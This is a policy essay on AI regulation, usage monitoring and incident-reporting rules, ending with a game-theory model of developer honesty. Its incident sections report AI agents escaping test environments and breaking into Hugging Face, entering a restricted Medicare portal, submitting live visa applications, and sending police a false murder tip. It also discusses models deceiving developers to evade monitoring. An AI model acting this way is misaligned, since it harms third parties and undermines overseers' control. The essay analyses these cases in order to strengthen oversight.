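Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article about Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, argues that a federal law would be worth having only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The patchwork is less costly than it could be because the three state laws share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine considers these laws to be a de facto national standard already. Londono's argument will be stronger if California adopts its own tests and other states adopt different ones.

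Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

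Without licences, a developer could more easily choose a lenient evaluator. The court test would also be hard for the government to meet, because the developer would hold most of the evidence and a risk can be serious long before it is imminent. But a judge would give some protection against officials who block one company's model to punish it or help a rival. That is a reasonable worry given the secrecy of the White House's testing framework. Congress could keep the judge, drop the requirement that the risk be imminent, and make the developer hand over its test records before the hearing.

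The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

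## What do outsiders learn about how released systems are used?

Most of the legal duties on Heron's developer apply around the launch. Afterwards, the developer can monitor how millions of people use the model, and it mostly decides what to tell outsiders. Routine monitoring covers ordinary use as well as the individual failures described in incident reports. It shows what people ask for, how often the model refuses, and how both change from month to month.

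### What the developer records and what it releases

Heron's developer can keep the text of conversations, the requests Heron refused, users' complaints, and the accounts its misuse detectors flagged. When Heron works as an agent, the developer can also log the files it opens and the commands it runs. If a bank builds an assistant on Heron, though, the bank receives its customers' conversations and may expect the developer not to look at them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) adds that open-weight models can run on privately owned machines, where nobody could easily collect usage data at scale.

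The company mostly releases statistics. Chatterji et al., in *How people use ChatGPT*, reported that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use by July 2025. The analysis excluded minors, as one of its authors told Harvard (2025), so it doesn't show how they use ChatGPT.

OpenAI now updates such figures regularly under the name Signals. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, and help with coding fell to 4.6%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). The figures exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that they probably understate technical use. The fall in coding requests may therefore partly reflect programmers moving from ChatGPT to Codex, rather than asking for less help with code.

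Google published a study of 15 million conversations in July 2026, according to Nordqvist's *What Google's new AI study tells us* (2026). For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations every day and linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Only 12% of these people were women, and Anthropic says they don't represent the general population.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. When OpenAI's February 2026 figures showed people using ChatGPT more for personal tasks, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) pointed out that this could help the company sell advertising.

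Misuse reports cover only the misuse that a developer has detected. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details they needed to check it or to look for the same attackers elsewhere. Such reports are still useful warnings, but a rise in reported cases may just mean better detection.

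### How conversations become totals

Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. Suppose Heron's developer uses the same method to learn what kinds of guidance people want.

1. The developer draws a sample of, say, 250,000 conversations.
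2. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
3. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
4. The software drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few users, or merges them with others.
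5. A second model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
6. Another model checks the descriptions for private information. If outside researchers will receive them, staff check them too.

The public might then learn that 3% of conversations were about the side effects of medicines.

An outsider can't compare that label with the conversations behind it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes what can go wrong. If the question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. It may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. When Anthropic checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description, but that check covered only topics. Nobody has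 published an accuracy figure for judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt.

These faults can exaggerate harm, but the minimum group size can hide it. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and Heron gives dangerous advice about drug doses in one conversation out of 10,000. The sample will contain about 25 of these, so they will be dropped or merged into a broader group. If Heron has 10 million conversations a day, the advice reaches about 1,000 people daily. Lowering the minimum would put privacy at risk. A better solution is to define the harm and count it with a classifier across far more conversations, but someone has to think of the harm first, and outsiders can't make the developer look for it.

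### Letting researchers ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose research questions about how people use Claude. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, and METR studied about 250,000 sessions with Claude's coding agent. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains the terms. The researchers received only grouped results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, material that would help people misuse Claude, and accuracy, but it could not veto inconvenient findings.

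The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Customers and regulators should know about results like this, although this one depends on Claude's classification of which tasks are consequential.

Anthropic removed or edited fewer than 5% of the categories in each study because they described how users got around its safeguards, and it told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic may well have been right, but Oxford couldn't check because it couldn't read the conversations.

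The pilot covered only consumer accounts, and Anthropic chose groups it already knew. Anthropic has published the data the researchers received, so their critics can at least work from the same totals. The next step would be for an outside body to select the researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model, since it lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms without relying on the companies' goodwill.

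### What outsiders gather for themselves

Some researchers get data from a company's users instead of from the company. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers analysed 3.4 million of those conversations. Health was the main subject of 10.2%. The share was 22% when the researchers used a classifier to check every conversation for health and also counted emotional support. A company could report whichever figure suited it without saying anything false.

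The panel also provides some evidence about over-reliance, which few benchmarks measure. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some may have checked the answers elsewhere, which the transcripts wouldn't show.

Other researchers collect conversations that people have put online. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from public links. People chose to share these conversations, so dull and embarrassing ones are probably missing.

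The AI Observatory combines seven existing collections, with 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes its co-leader, Anka Reuel, as saying of companies' usage reporting that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Her team found that Anthropic's filter for work-related use would have removed 48% of the Observatory's conversations. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), harassment or hate appeared in 27.5% of the omitted conversations, compared with 5.66% in Anthropic's analysis.

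Anthropic replied that its reports address its research teams' particular questions, which is fair for an index about the economy. But the index doesn't show everything people do with Claude. The Observatory can't show that either, because its sample is small and people may not donate their most sensitive conversations.

Test accounts show what a company does to its users. For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers used 42 chatbots as ordinary users would and recorded what the sites sent to third parties. They published the traffic logs, so others can check the work. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that outsiders should continuously monitor what AI systems tell people about politics, because a single test soon goes out of date.

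Outsiders can also use web traffic to estimate how many people visit chatbots, as the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* does for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But traffic figures don't show what people ask, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that there is little evidence about how intensely people use these systems. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes AISI-funded research that looks for mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. These reports can show that a bank is concerned about AI, but they don't usually include the conversations that led to the concern.

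Courts can obtain records that researchers can't. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and journalists reported what the conversations contained. Project Liberty, a group that campaigns on technology and its effects on people, wrote that OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the exchanges but nobody intervened. A lawsuit shows one case in detail but can't establish how common such cases are. Only OpenAI could supply that number. Two months after the lawsuit, it published an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

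### A survey that disagrees with the chat logs

In August 2026 outside evidence also contradicted developers' figures on which work tasks people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers which of their occupation's ten main tasks they did, and which of these they used AI for. They compared the answers with studies of conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4, so the companies' figures disagreed with one another as well as with the survey.

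The main reason seems to be that a classifier has the text of a conversation but usually no information about the user's job. A lawyer who pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording is drafting a contract, but the classifier labels the task as editing text. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes this task. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey.

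Surveys are imperfect too, because workers forget things and may hide their use of AI from an employer. The companies may also be right about what people type, but economists go wrong when they use those categories to work out which occupations use AI most, as several have done. David Deming, one of the survey's four authors, also worked on OpenAI's study, so the criticism is unlikely to come from a distrust of company data. The four had a second source to compare with that data, which most readers of a usage report lack.

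### Proposals for regular reporting

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) proposed that companies report regularly on who uses AI, how they use it and what harm it does. They pointed to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes totals. A few months later, Stein and colleagues listed figures that governments could request first. Some of these figures are now partly available.

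| Figure | Why a government might want it | What outsiders could find by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | To see how fast AI is spreading | Estimates from surveys and web traffic |
| Use by industry | To notice heavy reliance in, say, hospitals | Surveys; OpenAI's figures on its business customers |
| Use by region | To compare it with jobs and incomes | OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person |
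| Purpose of requests | To decide which uses need rules first | OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals, mainly for consumers |
| Use of tools such as web browsers | To judge how far AI acts by itself | Anthropic's ratings of Claude's autonomy |

Companies disclosed nearly all of their data in the table voluntarily. The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to publish regular usage figures. The EU's act does require monitoring after sale for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. However, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest. According to MINT Research, the policy writer Anton Leicht wants to require developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies.

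Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented patients and recovered medical histories in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real system, and auditors at Imperial College London failed to identify anyone in the pilot's data. Annamalai and his co-authors reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. They want formal guarantees, such as those of differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to the totals that one person's data makes almost no difference. The noise has little effect on a national total but can hide a rare harm. OpenAI already uses such techniques for Signals, according to its *How India uses ChatGPT*.

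Companies also worry that figures by industry or region would show rivals where to look for customers. A statistical office can reduce this risk by combining several companies' figures and publishing them after a delay. But if a market has only three or four large developers, one of them could subtract its own figures from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that government scanning of conversations would threaten political freedom. A tool that let a government find everyone who had asked Heron how to organise a protest would be dangerous, whatever the reason for building it. The best response is to send counts, never conversations, to a statistical office that can't pass them to the police. A later government could change those rules, but it couldn't recover conversations that the office never received.

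Cost is less of a problem for basic usage figures, because developers charge business customers by the amount of text they process and so already measure much of it. Anthropic, however, found its pilot of a detailed study slow and expensive to run. A sensible law would first require large developers to report simple totals, and leave detailed studies to funded researchers.

### Why little of this reaches the benchmarks

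The university group that wrote Heron's security questions would benefit from knowing what people use Heron for. But a benchmark needs complete tasks with a way to score the answers, and a usage study provides only categories and percentages. An entry such as "Help with spreadsheets, 4%" doesn't show which spreadsheets people needed help with, what was wrong with them or what a good answer looked like.

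Developers can do more than outsiders with information about how people use their systems. An Anthropic employee quoted by Willison said the company looked at the topics people brought to Claude, then hired people to write training data on those topics. So a finding about real use can improve the next model without changing the test outsiders use to judge it.

Benchmark writers can use public collections of conversations, but these may mislead them. Anthropic had its outside researchers try their questions first on WildChat, a public collection whose conversations are more often casual or creative than Claude's. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations. A benchmark based on WildChat could be misleading about Claude in the same way.

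Use also changes faster than most benchmarks do. Suppose a test writer in July 2024 gave writing 34% of the score, to match its share of ChatGPT requests. A model that scores 90 on writing and 60 on everything else would total 70.2. With writing at its 2026 share of 21%, the total would be 66.3, so the old test now overstates the model's score by about four points. Dave and colleagues built a similar mismatch into their simulation, but this one arises only because people changed their habits.

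The form of the work has also changed. In Anthropic's June data, people typically went back and forth 13 times to produce a blog post or article in chat, while the typical coding-agent session that produced one contained a single human request. Neither closely resembles a test that scores one reply to one question.

The French government runs a website where people put their own questions to AI models and vote on the answers, and it releases the questions and votes. In an October 2025 survey of people who had requested the data, 20% said they used it for evaluation and 32% for training models, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Publishing real questions therefore helps test writers, but it helps developers at least as much. Anyone who wants a private test set still has to write new questions.

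Developers could help without releasing any conversations. Anthropic already pays people to write training examples on the topics its users raise. It could give an independent group the same list of topics, along with how common each one is, and let the group write questions that the company doesn't see.

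## When a system causes harm, who is told, and how soon?

Suppose a hospital lets Heron, an AI system, update its patients' records, and Heron changes a drug dose for 30 patients. Three of them fall ill before a nurse notices the change. The hospital knows what happened, but Heron's developer may not hear of it unless the hospital reports it, and other hospitals that use Heron get no warning. Incident-reporting rules are meant to inform others quickly enough for them to act.

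A rule for reporting harm has to define which events count, who must report them, to whom, and how soon. It also has to set out how much the public is told and how whoever reports is protected. The definition of a reportable event matters most, because the deadlines and protections don't apply to events outside it.

### What counts, and how long a developer has

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the text that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds:

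- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and does harm.
- People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

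Only the last of these covers an event in which nobody gets hurt, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion. Heron's wrong doses don't fit the list well. Three patients are far fewer than the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk, and a mistaken update may be an ordinary error rather than a loss of control, a term the law doesn't define. The developer's lawyers could reasonably advise that there is nothing to report.

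If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may add to its report later but doesn't have to.

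New York copied California's four kinds of incident and cut the main deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain much time by prolonging its investigation, whereas in California it could argue that it had "discovered" nothing until the investigation ended.

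The European rules cover smaller harms. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code requires a developer to report any death, serious physical or psychological harm, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and large security breaches such as the theft of a model's weights. The deadlines, listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, are two days for disruption of infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If Heron's three patients were ill enough, the developer would have to report the case in Europe and eventually explain it.

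A separate European duty will require providers of high-risk systems to report incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | EU duty for high-risk systems |
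|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Smallest harm that counts | One injury from loss of control; no injury if a model's deception raises catastrophic risk | As California | Serious harm to one person; major cybersecurity breach | Serious harm to one person |
| Who reports | Developer of a frontier model | As California | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Provider of the system |
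| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities | National authority |
| First deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 2 days for the most urgent |
| What the public learns | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No publication required | No publication required |

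Both American laws leave gaps that the table doesn't show. They require every frontier developer to report, but set fines only for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The hospital sees the harm first but has no duty to report it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* opens California's portal to the public as well as developers, so the hospital can report there, but the state has to review only the developers' reports.

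Injured patients can't enforce the laws either. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and IRMI, which publishes guidance for the insurance industry, notes that New York's act gives private individuals no right to sue.

The first Californian totals are due on 1 January 2027 and go to the legislature and the Governor, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests in both states, but developers can still face prosecution. California's Attorney General can pass incident reports on to other agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to its own Attorney General, who enforces the act.

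### Hugging Face

SB 53 faced its first serious test in late July 2026, about seven months after it took effect, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

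OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the hack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported on 9 September that the state considered it below the law's threshold. That is a defensible reading of SB 53. Nobody was killed or injured, and a break-in at one company fell far short of $1 billion of damage. The models had got past OpenAI's controls, but for that to qualify, they would also have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

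The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents, including a model acting on its own in ways nobody had asked for. But an incident would have counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the event met that standard.

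A reporting threshold that excludes a successful break-in at another company is too high for a law meant to warn officials early. Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. If OpenAI knew of those episodes, a duty to report near misses might have warned other companies in time. There is still a case for a high threshold, because agents make unrequested changes all the time, mostly trivial ones, and a small state office that received every example could miss the important ones. Ziosi and colleagues count how to sort incident reports among California's main decisions in carrying out SB 53.

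### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives these dates and reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

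Two weeks after the notice, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Albanese calling the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". The emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within his own government as well.

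The delay mattered even if the model accessed only statistics, because for 84 days Services Australia had no reason to search its own logs, close the hole or check whether anyone else had used it. By September the agency was relying partly on OpenAI's account of what the model had done.

Whether a deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. A notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI discovered the breach on or after 26 August, and a 72-hour limit only if it did so on or after 7 September. If OpenAI had known since June, it would have missed either deadline by more than two months. If it discovered the breach in September, it could have met both, and the failure was that nobody had noticed the breach for so long.

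SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would fall below the threshold for the same reasons as the Hugging Face hack. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California, where the law lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", a term broad enough to include Australia, but the office decides whether to do so. Neither law requires a developer to tell the victim, except perhaps where the victim is also the appropriate authority to notify of a threat to life.

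### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic was quicker to tell the government about its incidents once it had found them. In one test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of an American visa form but instead submitted applications on the State Department's live site, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems.

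Anthropic published a report the next evening that also described a false murder tip one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police were told in early October. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

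Hoefer uses this case to separate two delays in any incident, the first between the event and the developer's discovery of it, and the second between that discovery and the developer telling someone. Reporting deadlines cover only the second. For the visa forms, that delay was at most about two weeks, while the application from May had gone unnoticed for more than four months. A 72-hour deadline would have brought Anthropic's notice forward by several days, but better monitoring could have brought it forward by months and might have stopped the 19 applications in August.

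None of this would have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The harm was small, although a false lead in a murder case wastes detectives' time and could send them after an innocent person.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to publish individual cases of misbehaviour by its agents. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases, most of which happened in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). People outside the company therefore typically learned of a case about four months or more after it happened.

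Publishing the list is still much better than publishing nothing, because other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own agents and evaluators can write tests for it. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and readers cannot judge how common such behaviour is from a count of 19 without knowing how many agent runs OpenAI searched and how thoroughly.

### A demand without a penalty

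The federal government reacted more strongly to the visa forms than to OpenAI's list. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, says this process is "not optional" and applies to every AI company. Officials also told Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".

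The statement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in days, or specify a penalty, and a press statement can't create a fine by itself. The task force mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, but companies outside that agreement have promised nothing. The government can put pressure on companies in other ways, since it buys AI systems and has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. Companies will probably report incidents they expect officials to hear about anyway, but it is much less clear whether they will report the rest.

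The task force first met formally several days later and assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

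Hoefer summarises these practices, which supply much of what the White House statement lacks. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if the main cause was an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agent was then doing what someone told it to do. The practices also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

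Companies that follow the practices keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before they restart the system. They can share reports of incidents and near misses with all three agencies, which would give officials much more information than California's short form. But the practices are voluntary, and California's compulsory form contains almost no guidance on what to report. Michael's process could connect the two by using the agencies' definition to determine when a company must report.

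### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21, about a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI had once opposed the law. Constantin calls the company the first major AI lab to ask for changes to it.

The duty to monitor is the best part of the proposal because it deals with the months before discovery. However, the definition is narrow and would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face hack well, but it would let a developer ignore many other kinds of misbehaviour.

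The table applies four definitions to the events of 2026. Except for California's position on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and officials might disagree with them.

| Event | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's proposal | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack | No | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably, if serious enough | Probably | Yes |
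| Visa forms | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | No | Probably |

The European entries are also uncertain because these incidents happened during tests. According to act legal, the Code's reporting duties cover a model's whole life, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to research models at all.

OpenAI would benefit from a narrow definition, because it wouldn't have to report most of its 19 cases if they didn't involve another organisation's secrets. It also made the proposal 20 days before it told Australia about the Medicare portal. Still, its definition would have covered two of the four events, while SB 53 probably covered none. California could accept the duty to monitor and use the federal definition of an incident. It could perhaps set a short deadline for reporting when an agent touches someone else's systems and require a quarterly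 summary for everything else.

### The public databases

Outsiders have built their own records, which don't depend on any legal threshold. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors check them and group them by incident. Most of these reports are news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards.

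According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. There are fewer incidents than reports, because an event covered by ten newspapers can add ten reports. Kolt and colleagues also found that the database recorded only tangible harm from systems already in use, leaving out near misses and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

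When a database relies on news stories, press coverage determines which incidents it lists and when. Such a database couldn't have listed the Medicare breach in June, because no journalist knew about it. Heron's wrong doses might never appear, since a hospital has good reason to settle privately. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will appear within hours. A rise in the yearly count may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people use it, or that editors have become more interested in the subject.

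These databases are useful for finding examples but unreliable for estimating rates. Unlike the reports in Sacramento, they are open to anyone. Governments could make the two kinds of record more useful together by sorting incidents into the same categories. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* aims for this by seeking alignment with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework. If California sorted its anonymised totals the same way, researchers could see which kinds of harm the newspapers miss.

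### Punishing the harm without punishing the report

A developer that expects punishment for harm will take more care but also be more reluctant to admit harm, which is a difficulty for every reporting rule. A frank report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

A developer can have a strong financial incentive to stay silent about an incident. Suppose the developer of Heron would lose $10 million in sales and legal costs if the public learned of the system's latest incident, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out if it stays silent. Silence would then cost $1 million on average, while an open report would cost the full $10 million. California's maximum fine for failing to report would raise the average cost of silence only to $1.1 million.

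To make reporting the cheaper choice, the state can raise the fine, make discovery more likely, or reduce what an honest report costs.

| Chance that outsiders find out | Cost of reporting | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | More than $90 million |
| 10% | $2 million | More than $10 million |
| 50% | $10 million | More than $10 million |
| 50% | $2 million | None |

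The American fines are large enough only for the last row. The European maximum, $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, is large enough for every row, if regulators would impose it. Whistleblowers and affected parties who keep good logs raise the chance of discovery. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less damaging to a company, which is the best argument for not publishing the reports at first.

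Secrecy also leaves customers using a system without knowing what went wrong. The White House asked for immediate, full transparency to the public, which helps customers but makes each report more expensive for the company. A staged rule would be better. The developer would tell the affected organisation and the authorities within days, then publish a summary once that organisation has had time to repair the damage, with a fixed date so that publication can't be postponed indefinitely.

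Developers also care about who receives a report. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that the recipient needs technical skill, good security, legal authority and independence. They would send accounts of incidents and near misses to other developers and outside experts as well as governments. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to report other than fear, although a company that thinks it has little to learn from its rivals could stay out.

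The federal arrangement does little to separate helping from punishing. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, and he also co-chairs the task force that demands the reports. A company that reports frankly to the task force may be giving evidence to the agency that investigates it. Michael's process could put the reports in a separate office that is barred from sharing them with enforcement staff, much as aviation does with its confidential reports.

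Such protection should cover the report but leave the underlying facts open to investigators. If Heron injures a patient, the patient's lawyers should still be able to obtain the hospital's records and the developer's logs, and the patient should receive compensation. Otherwise a developer could file a report mainly to put the evidence out of reach. Lower fines for prompt reports also make sense, but a developer that reports the same failure every few months isn't learning from it and should lose the discount.

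A developer that doesn't look for incidents is a harder problem than one that conceals them. It can't be fined for concealing what it never discovered, and its record looks better than that of a company that searches carefully. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. One reviews all of its agents' work and reports all 20. The other reviews a random 5%, so it expects to find one incident and has about a 36% chance of finding none. A customer who compares the published numbers will choose the second developer.

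Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly taken this risk, Anthropic in the same month that it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Competitors that have disclosed nothing may have safer agents or may know less about them. To tell the difference, outsiders need each developer to publish how much of its agents' work it monitors, how it searches for trouble, and how often it finds incidents that it planted to test the search. With those figures, a customer could see that the second developer's single incident implies about 20.

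## What changes when the same parties deal with each other again and again?

If outsiders find out that Heron's developer hid a bad result, they will trust the developer less when it releases Heron 2, so the developer has a reason to be honest now. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do, shows how strong that reason is.

### When honesty pays

Treat each release as one round. By hiding a bad result once, the developer gains *g*, say in extra sales. Outsiders find out with probability *q*. If they do, they stop taking the developer's word from the next round on, which costs it *v* in every round. The developer counts each round at a fraction *d* of the one before. If outsiders find out, it therefore loses

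*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*)

and honesty pays when

*q* · *dv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

All future rounds together are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) present rounds. With *g* = 3, *v* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, they must be worth at least six present rounds, so *d* must be at least 0.86. If outsiders have only a 10% chance of finding out, the future rounds must be worth at least 30 present rounds, so *d* must be at least about 0.97.

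*Tripartism*, an article on regulators and the firms they oversee (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991), quotes the political scientist John Scholz, who defined *d* as how much a player values later money multiplied by the chance it sees of another round. A developer that values next round's money at 95% of today's and sees a 90% chance of another round has a *d* of 0.855, just too low for honesty even when *q* is 0.5. A start-up running out of cash may therefore have more reason than a large company to hide a result.

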